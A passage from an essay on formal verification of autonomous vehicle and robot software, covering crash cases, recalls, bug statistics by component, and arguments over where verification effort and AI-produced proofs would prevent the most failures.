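A formal model could have exposed some of this. In testing, the system would have violated a rule that an object's recorded path must survive a change of class, and even a simple timing model would have included the one-second delay. But the delay was deliberate, so a checker would have reported it only if a specification ruled it out. The assumption about where people cross belongs to the environment model, and a proof could easily have relied on the same mistake.

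The NTSB named the safety operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, rather than any software component, and listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures among the contributing factors. A model of the car's software would not have covered the operator's inattention or Uber's procedures.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise autonomous car, which braked but hit her as well. The car stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 m. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had lost track of the pedestrian and misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact.

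Checking the decision logic alone would not have revealed this fault, because the logic responded correctly to a wrong input. To discover that the car could drive off with someone underneath, the engineers would have needed a model in which the impact classification could be wrong and a specification such as "after hitting a person, stay still until someone confirms that it is safe to move".

### Recalls

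In the United States, companies file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) even when the remedy is only a software update. Seven recalls from 2023 to 2025 illustrate the range:

| Date | Company | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Cruise | 300 | Mispredicted the movement of an articulated bus |
| November 2023 | Cruise | 950 | Could move off after a collision when it should stay still |
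| February 2024 | Waymo | 444 | Mispredicted the movement of a pickup truck under tow |
| June 2024 | Waymo | 672 | Hit a utility pole after underestimating the damage it would cause |
| May 2025 | Waymo | 1,212 | Could hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| May 2025 | Zoox | 270 | Mispredicted the movement of a car approaching from the side |
| December 2025 | Waymo | 3,067 | Could pass stopped school buses illegally |

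Prediction caused three of the seven recalls but accounts for only about 2% of the bugs in both studies of Apollo and Autoware. Seven selected recalls are too few to establish a rate, but underreporting could plausibly explain the difference. Although a wrong prediction can lead to a collision on the road, it doesn't crash the program and often only makes the car hesitate, so developers may not report it as a bug.

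Formal methods could have helped the Cruise car respond to the bus without improving its prediction. The car based its prediction on the front section of the bus, which it could no longer see, although the rear section was in view and slowing down. A separate check that applied the RSS following distance to the rear section would have made the car brake earlier. This check requires the car to detect the bus, but not to predict its movement.

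The towed truck shows how a software fault can affect a whole fleet. The truck was facing backwards and sat at an angle to the tow truck, so the prediction software got its motion wrong. One Waymo car hit it, and a few minutes later a second one did too. Every car with the same software has the same fault, whereas one human driver's mistake does not make the next driver more likely to repeat it.

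A car must not pass a school bus that is stopped with its red lights flashing, and this rule is easy to write in temporal logic. A monitor could check it on every trip if perception reported the lights reliably. The illegal passing alone doesn't show whether the software missed the lights or recognised them and drove on. In the utility pole collision, the planner apparently treated hitting an object as a penalty to weigh against others. A hard constraint against hitting solid objects would have ruled out that path.

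A crash can also happen without any component failing. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA opened an investigation. According to Waymo, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. The initial speed, 7.6 m/s, was almost the same as the shuttle's. If Waymo's account is right, the main question is whether the car should have been driving more slowly past parked cars near a school. The answer depends on what its designers assumed about children.

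Crash records over-represent faults that cause visible harm and leave out near misses that nobody reported. Investigators usually find several contributing causes, so any count of failures by component depends on which cause they treat as decisive.

### Attention and failures by component

The table below combines the counts. The research figures come from Azaiez and colleagues and can overlap. The bug columns give shares of the 499 driving bugs up to 2019, the driving bugs up to 2023 with an identified algorithm, and the 248 drone bugs in a single subsystem. They don't add up to 100% because the driving studies also cover tools, documentation and other software. The table omits the ROS study and the disengagement reports because they don't divide failures by component in a comparable way.

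| Component | Research attention (of 181 papers) | Driving bugs to 2019 | Driving bugs to 2023 | Drone bugs | Selected recalls (of 7) | Formal model available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and decisions | 17 on generating plans; probably many of the 117 with state-transition models | 27% | 38% | 27% (navigation) | 4, shared with perception | Action models for symbolic planners; rarely for geometric planning code |
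| Prediction of other road users | Not counted | 2% | 2% | Not counted | 3 | Limits on possible movement; learned models without a specification |
| Control | 12 with differential equations; 15 on generating controllers | 1% | 5% | 12% (actuation) | 0 | Differential equations and hybrid models |
| Functional modules, drivers and middleware | Not counted | 5% | 4% | 43% (hardware interface and communication) | 0 | Generated models for GenoM; mostly hand-built ones for ROS |
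| Localisation | Not counted | 11% | 6% (with maps) | 19% (state estimation) | 0 | Equations for the estimator; few models of sensor failures |
| Perception | Part of the 31 on learned components | 17% | 5% | Not counted | 4, shared with planning | Exact network, but only partial specifications |

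## Where verification effort should be concentrated: the competing arguments

The component that fails most often isn't necessarily the best one to verify. The benefit also depends on how many of its failures verification could prevent and how much the work would cost:

benefit = failure rate × share of failures that verification can remove ÷ cost

Nobody seems to have measured all of these for a real vehicle, so the figures in this table are invented. The rates are failures per 1,000 hours of driving, and the effort is in person-years.

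| Component | Failure rate | Removable share | Gain (failures prevented) | Cost | Gain per person-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 6 | 10% | 0.6 | 6 | 0.10 |
| Planning | 2 | 50% | 1.0 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Timing | 1.5 | 80% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.80 |
| Control | 0.5 | 90% | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |

Perception causes most of the failures here, but work on timing prevents twice as many as work on perception. Perception work would prevent the most only if it could remove more than 20% of perception's 6 failures, since 20% of 6 is 1.2, the number timing work prevents. Control rarely fails, but verifying it prevents more failures per person-year than verifying planning because its proofs take little effort.

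The ranking could easily change. Concurrency accounted for only 0.3% of the fixes in the largest study of bugs in driving software, so a rate of 1.5 for timing may be far too high. At a rate of 0.5, the gain for timing would drop to 0.4, the smallest in the table. A real calculation would also have to weight failures by harm, because a shuttle that hits someone does far more harm than one that stops for no reason.

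Farrell and colleagues describe a rougher way to plan verification. One group at their workshop scored case studies from 0 to 5 on ten characteristics, such as the complexity of perception and how quickly a human would have to take over. They suggest scoring verification techniques in the same way and choosing one whose profile fits the system. The group acknowledges that the scores are subjective. The method could help engineers choose a technique for a given robot, but it doesn't show which component to verify first.

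Researchers have proposed at least six priorities, and some researchers were involved in more than one proposal. Michael Fisher and Louise Dennis, for example, argue for verifying high-level decisions. They also took part in the workshop that singled out perception, and they co-wrote Leahy and colleagues' paper calling for better requirements.

### Functional modules first

Félix Ingrand has put much of his own effort into functional modules. Complete verification of a robot's software is "out of reach for now", according to Ingrand in *Verification of Autonomous Robots, a Roboticist Bottom Up Approach*, but engineers can still verify some properties of components and of their integration. His case for starting with functional modules, which Ingrand also makes in a later chapter, goes roughly like this:

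1. Engineers can prove something about a component only if they have a formal model of it.
2. Learned models aside, most models in deliberation software are already suitable for formal verification.
3. Functional modules usually lack formal models, but a framework such as GenoM can generate them from descriptions that its programmers write anyway.
4. Further effort will therefore achieve more on functional modules than on deliberation.

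The claim about deliberation is weaker for acting than for planning. In his work on Proskill, Ingrand notes that planning researchers have agreed on a few common languages, such as PDDL, and that ROS is the de facto standard for functional components. But acting has roughly one language per system, so formally translating one language helps few other robots. The claim also doesn't fit the geometric planning code, where many of the recorded driving bugs occurred. The qualifier "learned models aside" excludes most detectors and predictors.

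A good reply is that other proofs rely on the functional modules. Dal Zilio and colleagues say they can prove properties such as the maximum time data can take to pass through the software. The shuttle's braking proof needs this kind of limit. If a task can overrun undetected, the braking proof may not apply to the real shuttle, even if the mathematics is correct. Verifying timing is therefore more valuable than one would estimate by counting only the failures that timing causes by itself.

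Ingrand doesn't suggest that the whole field should work only on functional modules. He ended a talk in October 2018 by calling for deeper models that cover what the functional code computes, better links between functional and decision-level models, verification of learned models, and ways to account for people, whom he described as an "uncontrollable model". Only the first of these is about functional modules alone. He repeated all four at the end of a talk in November 2019, after his 2019 paper, *Recent Trends in Formal Validation and Verification of Autonomous Robots Software*, had appeared, and added that researchers should stop looking at toy robots if they want to stay in the loop.

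### Perception first

Farrell and colleagues describe the verification of vision-based perception as "one area of particular focus in the coming years" because many systems in the physical world, including cars and domestic robots, rely on recognising objects. They also note that the least reliable component heavily influences the reliability of the whole system. If that component is the detector, better planning and control can make the system only slightly more reliable. Existing specification languages can't express what makes a vision system correct, so they want new ones, perhaps based on scene graphs and on spatial and probabilistic logics.

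One of their examples shows what such a language would need to express. A car that mistakes a give-way sign for a stop sign will stop unnecessarily, but one that mistakes it for a 30 mph speed limit sign may drive straight into the junction. An ordinary accuracy score counts each mistake as one error, but a useful specification would treat them very differently.

The argument for verifying the least reliable component is a reason to make the detector more reliable, but a team could also do that by collecting more training data or adding a radar. To justify spending the money on verification, the team needs evidence that verification would remove a reasonable share of the failures. So far verification can remove few of them, because nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels.

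Advocates can reply that specifications are useful even without proofs. Testers can use a rule such as "never miss a pedestrian for five frames in a row" to decide what to count, and developers could use it to decide what to train for. If writing such rules raised the removable share from 10% to 25%, the gain in the table would rise from 0.6 to 1.5, the largest of the four.

Another response is to rely less on learned perception. Farrell and colleagues ask whether AI-based techniques should sometimes be limited to parts of a system that aren't safety-critical. LAAS goes further and says that false positives caused by minor changes in input prohibit the use of learned models in critical systems. Driverless cars with learned detectors already carry passengers, so this is too strong as a description of current practice. Avoiding learned models in critical roles is reasonable advice for a slow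 shuttle that can stop for any solid object, but less so for a motorway car that has to recognise hazards a long way ahead.

### High-level decisions first

Safety arguments for aircraft usually assume that the pilot will try to keep the aircraft safe, because nobody can inspect a pilot's intentions. When software makes the decisions, engineers can inspect how it chooses. Fisher (2019), in *Verifiable Autonomy and Responsible Robotics*, says that trustworthiness has at least two parts: whether a robot works reliably, and whether it is trying to help us rather than harm us. The kind of agent program that he and Dennis verify records its goals and the facts behind each choice, which gives "trying" a concrete meaning.

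Their argument is that engineers can't model the real world exactly, so they can't prove that an action will turn out well. They can prove, however, that the agent never chooses an action that its own data mark as dangerous. This is practical because high-level decisions depend on a limited number of discrete facts, such as "obstacle ahead", while other software handles exact speeds and positions. If an accident still happens, the proof rules out the agent having chosen a known danger, so the cause must lie in its information or in how the vehicle carried out the decision.

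The method depends on keeping the agent small. In *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (2014), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, Fisher says an agent's rules stay fairly transparent as their number grows, but the proof methods don't scale so well. When MIRI asked about a system with 100,000 rules, he said he hoped a good logical language could reduce them to 1,000 or even 100.

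Checks like these find bugs. Researchers tried to prove that a satellite's agent would always get back on its path after a disturbance. The proof failed because the agent could try to reach two places at once if a request to move somewhere else arrived during the recovery.

But this kind of check would miss many serious failures. When a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in 2023, it had misclassified the crash, and its decision logic responded as designed to that classification. A proof that the agent behaved as designed would have succeeded without preventing the harm. An end-to-end driving network may have no separate agent to check. Even where one exists, Leahy and colleagues say the range and complexity of its decisions remain difficult to specify.

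Fisher and Dennis can answer that systems should have a separate decision-making agent so that engineers can verify it. They can also argue that clear responsibility is valuable in itself to courts and the public, which the benefit formula leaves out because it counts only prevented failures. Their case is strong if the aim is to establish who or what was at fault, but weaker if it is to prevent as many accidents as possible.

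### Requirements, environment models and links between levels

Leahy and colleagues, an IEEE working group, consider precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verification. People expect a human driver to do something "reasonable", but engineers have to turn this expectation into software requirements. They also have to divide a goal for the whole vehicle, such as a maximum accident rate, into requirements for its sensors, decisions and actuators, and show that meeting these requirements achieves the goal. They then need to detect when a model no longer matches the vehicle or its surroundings. If any of these steps goes wrong, even a correct proof can provide little assurance that the vehicle is safe.

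*Cross-layer Formal Verification of Robotic Systems* (2024) shows one way to connect the levels. It starts with a model of the executive layer, which runs skills such as "go to this place", and links it to a model of the functional layer through shared events, such as a skill reporting success. These events must occur in both models together. The simplest functional model contains almost no detail about the robot. A more detailed version includes the distance to travel and the battery level, and doesn't allow the skill to succeed if the battery level is below 2.0. A checker using this version can rule out plans that depend on the robot arriving with a nearly empty battery.

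Taken literally, the demand for complete requirements would make verification impossible. Leahy and colleagues themselves say that nobody can model unknown aspects of an environment. Incomplete requirements are still useful. Proving that a shuttle's doors stay closed while it moves is worthwhile even if nobody has specified how the shuttle should handle a street parade.

It is also hard to judge how much this work would achieve, because requirements have no row of their own in the table. Better requirements prevent failures only once somebody builds or checks something against them, so their value comes from raising the removable shares of the other rows. If they raised planning's share from 50% to 65% and perception's from 10% to 20%, they would prevent 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 more failures per 1,000 hours, almost as many as all the planning work in the table.

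Requirements also benefit more than one team. Topcu and colleagues compare them to datasets in machine learning, which give researchers a common problem to work on. They think requirements agreed on across the research community could lead to new techniques and encourage regulators to adopt them. The ACAS Xu properties have already played this role for neural network verifiers, even though there were only ten.

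### A small verified safety layer

A safety layer such as Simplex lets engineers avoid verifying the most complicated software. Ingrand recommended a "safety bag" around learned components in both his talks, and LAAS describes safety monitors as the "ultimate safeguard" when offline methods reach their limits. Farrell and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in nuclear inspection, where industry practice requires an independent safety system alongside the main controller.

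This approach can have a large calculated benefit because one layer covers several components. Suppose it catches half of the perception failures, 40% of the planning failures and 20% of the timing failures. It would then prevent 3 + 0.8 + 0.3 = 4.1 failures per 1,000 hours, more than all the work in the table combined (3.25). Even if the vehicle had a safe fallback on only a third of its route, the layer would prevent about 1.4, still more than work on timing.

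These shares are the weak point of the argument. The layer catches half of the perception failures only if it has another way to detect the obstacles, and its false alarms may cause new failures. Farrell and colleagues also warn that engineers can constrain a system so much that it is safe only because it is no longer meaningfully autonomous. A shuttle that stops whenever anyone stands near the kerb would be an example.

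Leahy and colleagues raise a different objection, that a monitor can't determine how the vehicle should respond to a problem. A supporter of safety layers could answer that an imperfect response chosen in advance is better than none. This is convincing for a shuttle on a quiet street, where stopping is nearly always acceptable. For an aircraft or a car on a motorway, somebody has to verify the choice of response, which makes the safety layer larger.

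### Testing and statistics instead of proofs

Companies that operate driverless cars come closest to this position in practice, since they rely heavily on simulation and road testing. The argument for it is that a proof covers only what somebody put in the model, while a road test also exposes the car to things that nobody modelled. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human-Robot Teams* (2016) points out that model checking is exhaustive only over the states of a model. To make the model small enough for a tool to handle, engineers have to reduce the control algorithms, mechanics and code to a finite number of states, and in an open environment they may leave out a dangerous detail.

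The main objection to relying on real-world data is the amount of driving required. Leahy and colleagues give the example of a requirement for less than one accident per million hours, and say that gathering enough data would mean fielding unverified systems for a long time. Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes about three million hours without an accident. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days, and a fleet of 100 would need eight years. A single accident would raise the total to about 4.7 million hours. If the software changes halfway through, the earlier hours are evidence about the old version.

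Simulation is faster, but it brings back the problem of an incomplete model. Real-world data can also be unrepresentative. Leahy and colleagues say that any assumptions about the distribution of data "will very likely be wrong", which undermines statistical predictions at least as much as it undermines proofs.

Testing is also poor at finding rare combinations of events. The PX4 bug that left a drone in the air until its power ran out occurred only when the drone lost GPS and its battery then became critically low. If each event happens independently on one flight in 1,000, both happen on about one in a million. A model checker that allows any failure at any time could reach the combination in a few steps.

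Few people on either side want only tests or only proofs. *A Corroborative Approach* combines the two for the Bristol robot that hands over table legs. Farrell and colleagues suggest asking which questions formal methods can answer best, instead of assuming they are always the right method. For a shuttle, a proof is a good way to establish whether any task can miss its deadline, and tests are a good way to measure how often the detector misses a child in the rain.

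### Why the gains don't simply add up

The table assigns each failure one cause, but real failures often have several, so the total benefit can be smaller or larger than the sum of the gains.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out 15.5 m ahead of the shuttle, which normally needs 12 m to stop. If the detector misses four frames, the shuttle has 12.3 m left when it detects the pedestrian and still stops in time. If instead a late task adds a tenth of a second to the response, the shuttle needs 12.8 m and has 15.5 m, so it also stops in time. If both happen, the shuttle needs 12.8 m but has only 12.3 m, and it hits the pedestrian. Fixing either fault would prevent the accident, so an analyst who counts it under both perception and timing will expect to prevent two accidents when there is only one.

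On an icy road that allows braking of only 2 m/s², the shuttle needs 20 m to stop, so it would hit the pedestrian even with a perfect detector. If the detector also misses five frames, fixing it won't prevent the collision unless the engineers also make the shuttle slow down on ice. Slowing down may not be enough by itself either. Each fix may therefore look worthless when evaluated alone, even though the two together could prevent the accident.

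Some failures can't be attributed to a single component. In the car that could get stuck stuttering in a junction, the steering limit, the safety system and the planner were each reasonable on their own, and the problem came from how their settings interacted. Farrell and colleagues list such unexpected interactions among the main difficulties of combining subsystems developed independently by different teams. This supports verifying the links between components, even though bug reports wouldn't list those links as the component at fault.

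Engineers can measure some of these effects in simulation by replacing a component with a perfect version. Suppose a set of test scenarios produces ten crashes with the real software, six with perfect perception, eight with perfect timing and two with both. Perfect perception prevents four crashes and perfect timing prevents two, but together they prevent eight, so at least two of the crashes require both improvements. The number is higher if some of the other crashes could be prevented by either improvement alone. Four components require 16 combinations of runs, which is feasible. The results still depend on whether the simulator includes the interactions that matter on the road.

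### What changes when AI makes proofs cheap

Formal proofs have traditionally taken a lot of skilled labour. The original proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years, including the development of methods and tools, for roughly 8,700 lines of C. At the same rate, proving the 14,000 lines in Minnie's codels would take about 32 person-years. If AI cut the labour by a factor of a hundred, it would take about four person-months.

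Results in mathematics suggest that a large reduction is plausible. In 2026, AI agents working under human direction at the company Axiom Math produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and agents at Anthropic did the same for Fermat's Last Theorem. Each project took less than a month.

Proofs about robot software are usually less deep than these but involve many tedious details, such as array limits and rounding. Ingrand complained that the SAMS method required annotations for every function, and AI agents are well suited to writing them. The savings will probably be smaller where computing time is the main obstacle. An AI can write a model of a drone's mission in minutes, but a model checker may still take days to explore it, unless the AI also finds a simpler model or a proof that avoids the search.

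Splitting the invented effort figures from the first table into effort on the proof and effort on the specification and models helps to estimate the effect on priorities. The last column shows the gain per person-year if the proof takes a tenth of the effort and the rest stays the same.

| Component | Gain | Proof cost | Specification and model cost | Gain per person-year now | With cheaper proofs |
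|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.6 | 1 | 5 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Planning | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Timing | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.00 |
| Control | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 1.61 |

At first, making proofs easier increases the advantage of verifying timing, control and planning software, because engineers can already write specifications for much of it. Perception barely benefits. But once a team has done all the work in the table, 6.75 of the original ten failures remain, and perception causes 5.4 of them, or 80%. Making proofs even easier then achieves very little, so the team needs to find out what else it can specify.

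When proofs take little effort to produce, it also becomes practical to verify a system repeatedly. Topcu and colleagues stress that assurance depends on context and isn't "once-and-for-all". The Autoware team had to redo old proofs because the prover had changed, and an AI agent could take over this kind of work. Leahy and colleagues imagine a vehicle that updates its own verification when conditions change, and note that verifying the "reverifier" then becomes a challenge. For formal proofs, a small trusted checker solves part of this problem because it can reject a wrong proof whoever wrote it, but it can't determine whether the vehicle chose the right new assumption about the road.

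### Whether AI can write the specifications too

The same difference between proofs and assumptions is the main reason to expect specifications and models of the world to become the bottleneck. A proof checker catches wrong proofs but not wrong specifications. If an AI writes that a shuttle must "eventually" stop for pedestrians, the checker will accept a proof of that even if the shuttle could stop too late. Mathematicians have less trouble with specifications because a theorem like Fermat's Last Theorem has a one-line statement that everyone agrees on.

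The opposing view is that AI can also write specifications, and that it only has to do better than people, who make plenty of mistakes. One team that formalised its own requirements for a robotic arm specified at least zero grasping points, a condition that is always met. Language models have already translated many driving laws into logic, though with errors, and newer models should make fewer. An AI could also read thousands of accident reports and suggest requirements that engineers had overlooked.

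Proofs that take little effort can also help find bad specifications. Engineers can plant faults in a program, for example by reversing the sign of the speed that Mana's compute_speed returns, and check whether the proof still succeeds. If it does, the specification is missing something. This used to take too much work on a large scale, because each altered program needed a new proof attempt. An AI could try thousands of altered programs overnight and show an engineer only the surprising ones.

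Ingrand quotes a prediction from 2014 that "specification and programming will be done within the same language", which should make it easier for programmers to write specifications. But if one AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, it may make the same mistake in all three. An AI that assumes pedestrians only cross at crossings could write a planner that relies on this assumption, a specification that permits it and a valid proof that the planner meets the specification. A second model or a human reviewer could catch the mistake if they don't share the assumption.

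The optimists are probably right about the drafting, but AI seems less likely to remove the need for decisions and measurements. Someone with authority has to decide how much risk is acceptable, or how long a shuttle may hold up traffic to avoid a small chance of hitting a person. An AI can work out the consequences of each choice, but it can't prove which one a town should prefer.

Measuring how often a rare event happens takes time, even if the analysis takes almost no effort. Suppose one person in 100,000 steps into the shuttle's path, and engineers want to observe about 30 such events to estimate the rate roughly. They need records of three million people. AI can easily extract these records from video, but a shuttle that passes 1,000 people a day will take more than eight years to pass that many. A fleet of 100 shuttles could do it in a month, but the average rate across all their routes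 might be far lower than the rate on the street outside a school.
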